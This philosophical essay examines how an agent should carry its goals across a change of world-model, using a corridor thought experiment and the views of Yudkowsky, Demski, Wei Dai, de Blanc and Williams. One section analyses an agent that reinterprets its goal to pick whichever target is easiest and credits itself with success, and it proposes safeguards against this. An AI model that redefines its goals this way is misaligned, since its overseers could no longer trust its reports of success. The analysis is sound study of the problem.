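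Yudkowsky sometimes advises people to go back to the feelings they had before they adopted a mistaken theory, instead of translating their old goal. Suppose they had come to believe that heat was a fluid and that this fluid made warmth good. If they looked for whatever most resembles the fluid, they might end up valuing electricity. It would be better to return to their earlier feelings about warmth and attach those to molecular motion. Someone who thought that goodness was whatever God wanted, and then lost faith, has similar options. She could grieve forever, look for the nearest thing to God, or go back to the moral feelings she had before she adopted that theory. Yudkowsky considers all three consistent but finds the last most appealing.

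This advice suits the believer who used to help her neighbours because she wanted to please a god. It doesn't require her to say that she had wanted to be kind for its own sake all along, which she knows is false. If she has feelings that favour kindness, she can act on them now.

Other agents have no earlier feelings or reasons to consult. Yudkowsky imagines aliens born with the sense that their Hive Queen knows everything and that whatever she commands is right. If they discover that she is not omniscient, they might decide to obey queens who know a great deal, or try to build one who knows as much as possible. The corridor agent resembles these aliens. Its programmer may have had reasons for choosing the numbers in its table, but the agent's own goal begins with those numbers.

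### Utilities without a lowest level

A rescue carries values from one description of the world to another. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) questions the assumption that makes a rescue necessary, which is that an agent's values must apply to complete states of the world. He calls one version of this assumption *reductive utility*. On this view, each possible world is a complete physical arrangement, and a computable function gives each world a number. If the universe consists of quarks and an agent cares about beauty, its utility function has to include a way to detect beauty in arrangements of quarks. When the agent's theory of physics changes, the function needs a new set of worlds to apply to.

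Demski prefers a framework developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. The agent assigns probabilities and values directly to propositions it can think about, such as "the room is warm". It doesn't need a list of complete worlds, because it may always be possible to describe a situation in more detail. Chairs and quarks have equal standing, since the agent infers both from experience. Demski doubts that people have a utility function, and finds it more plausible that they have expectations about propositions.

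The values must fit together. The value of a proposition is the average value of the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. For any propositions E and A,

V(E) = P(A | E) · V(E and A) + P(not A | E) · V(E and not A)

This works well for heat. Suppose an agent cares only about whether the room is warm, and assigns a value of 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. When it learns about molecules, it adds propositions about how they move. If it becomes certain that the room is warm whenever the molecules move fast, the formula gives "the molecules are moving fast" a value of 1. The agent has learned something new about warmth, much as it might learn that the heating is on, without having to replace the word "warm".

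In the old corridor, the agent gave a value of 1 to both "I am two steps from the left end" and "I am one step from the right end", because it was certain that the two went together. It therefore gave a probability of zero to being two steps from the left end but not one step from the right end. The formula multiplies the value of that possibility by zero, so any value would have been consistent with the agent's other values. In the longer corridor, the agent is in that position on square 3. The same problem arises on square 4, which is one step from the right end but not two steps from the left end. The agent can therefore keep every proposition it had and still have no values for these two squares.

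The agent could try to keep "I am at C" as a separate proposition with a value of 1, and treat it as uncertain which square C is. Let p be the probability that C is square 3, and 1 − p the probability that it is square 4. If p does not depend on where the agent is standing, square 3 has value p and square 4 has value 1 − p, so the agent should go to whichever is more likely to be C. But p makes sense only if there is a fact about which square C is, which the deflationist denies. Choosing p without such a fact amounts to choosing a bridge map.

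So Demski's framework makes translation unnecessary where evidence connects the old propositions with the new ones. Elsewhere, the translation is made in choosing probabilities or values. A review published below his post objects more generally that the framework only hints at a solution until someone explains in what language the agent forms its propositions and how observations should change their values. Demski hopes that logical induction, a theory of reasonable belief about claims one has not yet proved, can explain the second. The reviewer was not convinced, and added that another approach, infra-Bayesian physicalism, handles changes of ontology without giving up utility functions.

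An agent could reduce the problem by never being certain of its model. If it had given some probability to being two steps from the left end but not one step from the right end, it would have needed a value for that possibility, and that value would have settled how good square 3 is. But this works only for possibilities the agent can already describe, and it gives the realist the fact about the old goal that deflationists say is unnecessary.

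### Whether people have a procedure at all

According to the computer engineer Wei Dai, people who wanted to face an ontological crisis fully would have to describe the world in terms of physics and restate everything they care about in those terms. He thinks we have little idea how to do this. In practice, people keep their old picture of the world and their old values, and add rules for consulting physics in a few situations. Someone who learns that apples consist of atoms goes on eating apples. Wei Dai considers this approach rather clever, because it lets people use physics without deciding exactly which movements of particles constitute pain or themselves.

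This is a little like Demski's agent, which keeps its old propositions and adds new ones. It also weakens the evidence from heat. People easily accept that heat is molecular motion, but perhaps only because they rarely have to apply their values to a world described entirely as particles. If they had to decide whether some unfamiliar pattern of particles was in pain, they might find they had no translation to apply. Wei Dai therefore questions whether people's values are sure to survive a full crisis largely unchanged.

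Wei Dai also warned against what he called selective nihilism, discarding values one at a time because physics has no place for them. Many people care about physical continuity and would refuse to enter a teleporter that destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. The argument that this is foolish because fundamental physics contains no such continuity would apply equally to caring about pain and happiness, which few people would give up. He advises keeping all our apparent values until we understand ontological crises better, because we may not be able to recover a value we discard by mistake.

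This gives some support to Yudkowsky's default without any claim about what the old values meant. It also suggests testing a rescue by asking whether the argument for dropping one value would apply equally to values one intends to keep. But an agent that takes the advice and goes on valuing C still has to decide where to walk.

### Keeping a goal and changing it

The main objection to deflationism is that it seems to remove the difference between keeping a goal and changing it. Suppose the agent starts going to square 1 and says that "C" translates as "square 1". If no fact about the old goal makes this translation wrong, the agent seems entitled to say that it has kept its goal, and any agent could then say the same after any change.

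A deflationist can reply that translations can be judged by standards even if no hidden fact underlies them. "Square 1" is a bad translation of "C" because it preserves neither distance and makes the agent wrong about nearly everything it said. Most changes of goal don't involve a disputed translation. If a man wanted tea yesterday and wants coffee today, he translates yesterday's "tea" as "tea" and says that he has changed his mind. The believer who lost her faith can likewise say that she wanted to please a god and no longer does.

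Ebbs, who is not a deflationist of this kind, gives a further reply. An American who hears a Londoner say that there aren't many robins left may later learn that British robins are a different species. He then changes how he understands "robin" but relies on his understanding of the rest of what she says. Ebbs argues that all such corrections are local in this way. Similarly, when an agent asks whether it has kept one goal, it can take most of its other words at face value. It does not need to compare its whole language with the facts from outside.

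Squares 3 and 4 remain a special case, since an agent can go to either and say that it has kept its goal. A deflationist will accept this and deny that anything is missing. Also, once the agent has chosen, there is again a difference between keeping its goal and changing it. If it adopts square 3 and moves to square 4 a year later, it has changed its goal, because "square 3" is now part of its own language and needs no translation.

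Repeated discoveries cause more trouble. Suppose the agent chooses square 3 in the five-square corridor because it is still two steps from the left end. Then the corridor turns out to have six squares, so the agent translates its latest goal and chooses square 4, which is still two steps from the right end.

| Corridor | Goal | Steps to the left end | Steps to the right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four squares | C | 2 | 1 |
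| Five squares | Square 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Six squares | Square 4 | 3 | 2 |

Each translation preserves one of the two distances, so the agent can say each time that it has kept its goal. Yet square 4 of the six-square corridor has neither of C's distances, and the agent would have chosen square 3 or square 5 if it had translated "C" directly. A realist who thinks that "C" always meant "two steps from the left end" can say that the agent went wrong at the second discovery. A deflationist has to add a rule, such as keeping the first utility function and model and translating from those every time. An agent that wants to avoid drift has a good reason to adopt this rule, but it must then decide how far its latest goal should give way to the first.

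## What each view tells the agent to do

Whatever the agent believes about its old goal, it has to stop somewhere in the corridor. Suppose it starts at the left end of the five squares. Stopping at C is worth 1 and each step subtracts 0.1, so walking to square 3 subtracts 0.2 and walking to square 4 subtracts 0.3. Only the square where it stops counts. If passing through were enough, the agent could satisfy both readings of its goal by walking through square 3 to square 4.

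| Where the agent stops | Net value if C was square 3 | Net value if C was square 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Square 1, without moving | 0 | 0 |
| Square 3 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Square 4 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

Squares 2 and 5 are worse than square 1 on both readings, so the agent can ignore them.

### Three ways to use the same numbers

A realist agent may believe that one reading is true and have no idea which. If it gives each reading an equal chance, each square is worth 0.5 before costs. After costs, square 3 is worth 0.3 and square 4 is worth 0.2, so the agent goes to square 3.

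An agent that uses de Blanc's published bridge map goes to square 4. The map gives that square a value of 1 and square 3 a value of 0.496, so their net values are 0.7 and 0.296.

A more cautious agent ranks one option above another only if it is better on both readings. It therefore ranks neither square above the other. It also doesn't rank walking to either square above staying at the left end, because each walk achieves nothing on one of the readings.

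The realist thinks that C was one square or the other, so the values of the two squares add up to 1. De Blanc's values add up to about 1.5, because his map can match both squares with the old third square. The cautious agent never combines the two readings, so it cannot decide on the basis of saving a step.

The realist's choice depends heavily on the agent's probabilities and starting position. The agent would switch to square 4 if it gave C less than a 0.45 chance of being square 3. With equal chances, it would also choose square 4 if it started at the right end, because square 4 would then be nearer. An agent that uses de Blanc's map is less sensitive to costs. From the left end, it prefers square 4 unless the extra step costs more than 0.504.

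### Paying to find out

If the realist agent could learn the true reading before setting out, it would always walk to the right square. Half the time that would be worth 0.8, and half the time 0.7:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75

Without this knowledge the agent expects 0.3, so it should accept a loss of up to 0.45 to examine its past. That is more than it would lose by walking the whole corridor. The agent might search its old records, question its programmer or run a copy of its earlier self.

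Unreliable evidence is worth less. If the records point to the true square 80 per cent of the time, an agent that follows them has an expected value of 0.55, so they are worth 0.25. If they are right 55 per cent of the time or less, they are worth nothing, because following them is no better than going straight to square 3.

An agent that thinks there is no fact should give up nothing to discover one. Williams (2017) remarks in *Indeterminate Oughts* that hoping, wondering and gathering evidence seem out of place for someone who already knows that there is no fact. The agent may still have other reasons to look at its past. For example, it might want to serve its programmer's purposes from now on, and so want to know whether she cared about the door or the window. An agent that is unsure whether there is a fact should give up less than a realist should. If it gives realism a 20 per cent chance,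 and a search would certainly find any fact there is, it should give up at most 0.09, which is less than it would lose by taking one step.

The realist should pay for an inquiry only if it could reveal the fact. Epistemicism, which Timothy Williamson defends, is the view that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. According to Williams, Williamson thinks these boundaries depend on small details of how a whole community uses a word. A correct guess about a boundary could therefore easily have been wrong, so it isn't knowledge. An agent that took this view of "C" would go to square 3, like any other realist with equal chances, but wouldn't pay for an inquiry. A temporal externalist wouldn't pay to examine the past either, because on that view the old meaning depends partly on what the agent does next.

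### Choosing when there is no fact

Robert Williams, who criticised Lewis's use of naturalness, has also studied how to act when nothing settles a question that matters. His *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014) describes a selfish man, Alpha, who is about to enter a machine. It will change him so much that there will be no fact about whether Omega, the person who comes out, is Alpha. A broker offers to make Omega rich if Alpha pays 100 dollars now, which Alpha would otherwise spend on a party.

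| | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse | 10 | −90 |

Alpha knows what the machine will do. He also knows that neither column is determinately the right one, but this doesn't tell him how to combine the two. If the machine instead gave him an even chance of survival, the expected value would be 0 for investing and −40 for refusing, so he should invest.

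Under a rule called Caprice, an option is permissible if it is best on at least one reading. Alpha may therefore invest or refuse. The corridor agent may go to square 3 or square 4, but it may not stay at the left end, which is best on neither reading. Caprice is stricter here than the cautious agent's rule, which permits all three options.

Williams adds a second rule, Randomize, under which the agent chooses each option with a probability equal to the proportion of readings that make it best. If there is one reading for each square, about half of the agent's duplicates would stop at square 3 and half at square 4. Williams wants the choices to vary because a fixed policy would seem to settle what the facts leave open. Alpha would be treating Omega as someone else if he always refused, and as himself if he always invested. The philosopher Isaac Levi preferred a different second rule, which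 is roughly to take the options that are best on some reading and choose the one whose worst outcome is least bad. In the corridor this is square 3, where the agent can lose at most 0.2, compared with 0.3 at square 4.

Williams's rules do not allow compromise. He imagines a patient for whom there is no fact about whether she is alive or dead. Her doctors can give her an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. If they were merely uncertain whether she was alive, the cheap treatment might be sensible. His rules forbid it, because the expensive treatment is best if she is alive and no treatment is best if she is dead.

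The ban also covers flipping a coin. Using a coin to decide between squares 3 and 4 would give the agent an expected 0.25 on either reading, which is less than the best option offers on each. So the agent may choose at random, but not by flipping a coin. Williams accepts this result. He thinks someone who chooses at random makes up their mind, whereas someone who flips a coin tries to stay neutral. An agent that wanted the best guaranteed expectation would flip the coin, since 0.25 is better than the 0 it gets by staying put.

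The ban is hardest to accept when the compromise is good. Suppose another place in the corridor had a net value of 0.69 on both readings. Under Caprice, the agent would have to reject it and choose a square worth −0.2 or −0.3 on one of the readings.

The philosopher Adam Elga found another difficulty. In a corridor version of his puzzle, the agent might be offered 0.05 to wait a minute before it chooses. Waiting keeps every option open, so the agent should take the offer. But it knows that it will then choose at random, which has an expected value of 0.25 on either reading. Waiting is therefore worth 0.3, while walking to a square at once is worth 0.8 on one reading and 0.7 on the other. Waiting is not the best option on either reading, so the rules seem to forbid it.

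Williams gives two main answers. The agent could judge complete plans instead of single actions. The plan "wait, then walk to square 3" is worth 0.85 if C was square 3, so it beats walking there immediately. People cannot plan for every contingency, so he lets them commit to a plan gradually.

His other answer, which attracts him but which he considers more controversial, is that an agent that acts on a reading comes to believe it. On the reading where C was square 3, it is rational to go to square 3 after waiting, so an agent that assumes it will be rational can expect to go there. Once it has acted, it believes that C was square 3. It resembles Jackman's islander Edwin, who is sure he has always used his word the same way, except that it knows its belief is arbitrary.

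### What could justify the weights

Other accounts of truth give other rules. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams imagines a bower bird that values blue objects and can make either one blue object or two borderline ones. If it is neither true nor false that the borderline objects are blue, they add nothing to the number of truly blue objects. If it is both true and false, they add 2. If truth comes in degrees, they add 1.2 when each is blue to degree 0.6, which beats the single blue object, but only 0.8 when each is blue to degree 0.4.

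These figures assume that the bird wants there to be objects of which it is true that they are blue. If it simply wants blue objects, the value of the borderline ones is unsettled on the first two accounts. The agent's stored utility function does not distinguish wanting to stand at C from wanting it to be true that it stands at C. With the second goal, the three accounts lead to different walks.

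| "Square 3 was C" and "Square 4 was C" | Net value of square 3 | Net value of square 4 | Where the agent stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither true nor false | −0.2 | −0.3 | Square 1 |
| Both true and false | 0.8 | 0.7 | Square 3 |
| True to degree 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Square 3 |

The top row follows from partial denotation, according to which neither sentence is true or false. This result seems wrong because an agent that wanted to reach C would never set out.

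Williams also applies these accounts directly to what an agent may do. Suppose someone has promised the bird something blue, and has a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. Surely they should bring the spoon. But the accounts on which a borderline claim is neither true nor false, or is both, would also permit the fork, in the versions he thinks give usable advice. The account with degrees of truth gives the right answer, because it is truer that they may bring the spoon than that they may bring the fork.

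Degrees of truth require weights, and so does Randomize. For a realist the weights are probabilities, and evidence can show that they were badly chosen. It is less clear what could make weights right when there is nothing to be uncertain about. Williams sometimes speaks of counting readings, but in the corridor the result depends on how we list them. If we list the two descriptions of C, one for each square, square 4 gets half the weight. If we list the five places where the agent could add its fifth letter, it gets three fifths, and if we list only the three places that keep A and D at the ends, it gets two thirds. De Blanc's second map, from old squares to new ones, gives another set of weights.

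| Source of the weights | Weight of square 4 | Net value of square 3 | Net value of square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two descriptions of C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Five places for the new letter | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Three places that keep A and D at the ends | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| De Blanc's second map | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

An agent that averages the readings goes to square 3 with the weights in the top row and to square 4 with the weights in any other row. We might prefer the weights that account for what the agent can see at the ends. But this helps only if similarity to the old layout is what matters, and a programmer who cared about the door would disagree that it is.

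One could instead take the weights to express how much the agent now cares about each of C's old distances. They would then be part of its new goal, so they would need no evidence and could not be right or wrong about its old goal.

Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, treats choices between conflicting values as choices under indeterminacy. The agent's position is similar, since its goal has turned into two goals that conflict. The philosopher Ruth Chang has pointed out that adding a small bonus to one option does not resolve such conflicts. Someone who cannot decide between an arts charity and a charity for the homeless will usually remain undecided even if one of them would receive an extra penny. If she had thought the two equally good on average, the penny would have decided her choice. An agent with equal probabilities for its two squares would likewise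 let a small saving decide, whereas an agent that follows Caprice would not have to.

### An agent that picks the easier goal

An agent that is free to choose its translation may choose whichever goal is easiest to satisfy. Without limits, it could translate "C" as "square 1", stay where it is and credit itself with the full value of 1. Even if it must choose between squares 3 and 4, it could choose square 3 whenever it starts from the left and square 4 whenever it starts from the right. Caprice alone doesn't prevent the agent from switching like this on separate occasions. Williams notes that Caprice permits an optimist, who always acts on the reading that offers the highest value.

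The agent can guard against this by judging each translation by its old goal, wherever that goal was clear. Adopting "square 1" would keep it at the left end, which is definitely not C, so an agent that still cares about its old goal has no reason to adopt it. The old goal doesn't distinguish between squares 3 and 4, so the agent may still go to the nearer one. This is reasonable, since a realist who thought the two squares equally likely to be correct would go there too.

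This test gives less guidance to a believer who has lost faith. Her old goal of pleasing a god was clear, but she can't achieve it because the god doesn't exist. Kindness to others and her own comfort are equally useless for that goal, so the test would not rule out choosing comfort.

Programmers could also fix the bridge map in advance. De Blanc suggested specifying the goal in one ontology and translating it automatically into all the others before turning the agent on, so that the agent would have no translation to choose. His criterion also doesn't depend on what the agent wants or how far it has to walk, so it cannot favour an easy goal.

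However, the programmers would have to specify the possible ontologies beforehand, perhaps as a family such as corridors of every length, and the agent might discover something outside that family. They would also have to fix the search procedure in advance, because De Blanc's search produced different maps from different starting points. An agent that could repeat the search could keep whichever map it liked.

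A third safeguard is consistency over time. Suppose Alpha invests, as he should if he is Omega. The broker then offers him half his money back to cancel the contract, and he accepts, as he should if he is not Omega. He has lost 50 dollars and gained nothing on either reading. To prevent this, Williams has the agent keep a list of the readings not yet ruled out. When the agent does something that is best on only some of them, he crosses off the others.

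In the corridor, the agent's first two steps to the right don't rule out either reading, because both squares lie in that direction. When the agent stops at square 3 or walks past it, it rules out one reading and must keep to the other on later trips. This prevents it from changing its goal to suit each day's starting point, but it can still choose the more convenient reading the first time.

Consistency can also reduce the value the agent gets. Suppose half of the agent's trips start from each end of the corridor. Its average net value per trip then depends on its policy.

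| Policy | If C was square 3 | If C was square 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to square 3 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Always go to square 4 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Go to whichever square is nearer | 0.35 | 0.35 |

An honest realist that gives each square an equal chance of being the right one expects 0.3 per trip from either consistent policy and 0.35 from going to the nearer square. It should therefore switch between squares too. From outside, it would look exactly like an agent that reinterprets its goal to suit itself, and a consistency rule would stop both agents from switching.

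The self-serving agent counts every trip as a success and credits itself with 0.85 on average, while the honest agent expects half of its trips to fail. The honest agent would give up as much as 0.45 per trip to learn which square C was, and the self-serving agent would give up nothing.

### Heat, the third square and the god again

The views agree about heat, differ about the third square and give several kinds of answer about the god.

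| View | Heat | Third square | A god who does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism, with equal chances | Keep the molecules moving | Go to square 3, and pay up to 0.45 to learn the truth | The goal is clear, but nothing satisfies it |
| Partial denotation, with Caprice | Keep the molecules moving | Go to either square | No candidate satisfies the goal |
| Temporal externalism | Keep the molecules moving | Go to either square, which may help settle what C was | The goal lapses if no successor is close enough |
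| Deflationism | Keep the molecules moving | Go to either square and translate "C" to match | The words still translate, and the agent may give up the goal |
| De Blanc's bridge map | Keep the molecules moving, if the two models match well | Go to square 4 | New states still get values, perhaps for kindness |
| Yudkowsky's default | Value molecular motion as one valued heat | No verdict between the squares | Return to the feelings one had before the theory |

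Physical evidence matters on all of these views in the case of heat. If experiments had shown that molecular motion doesn't make thermometers rise, the agent shouldn't adopt it as the successor to heat on any of them. Likewise, evidence that the god exists after all would restore the believer's old goal on every view.

For the third square, evidence can help realists who agree on what kind of fact fixed the goal. If it was the programmer's intention, she may remember what she intended. If it was the earlier agent's dispositions, one could run copies of that agent and see whether they all go to the same square, regardless of how they learn about the fifth square.

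Tests, such as offering an agent a small bonus or a chance to buy information, can also show which decision rule it follows, but not that the rule is correct.

No observation would show which of partial denotation, temporal externalism and deflationism is correct. Their supporters can agree about every trip, record and memory and still disagree about whether C had been square 3. A failed search wouldn't prove that there was no fact either, since a realist can always say that the fact left no trace.

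A failed search should still affect how much a realist values another. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a discoverable fact exists, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. The first search is worth about 0.11. If it finds nothing, the chance that such a fact exists falls to one third, and a second search is worth 0.075.
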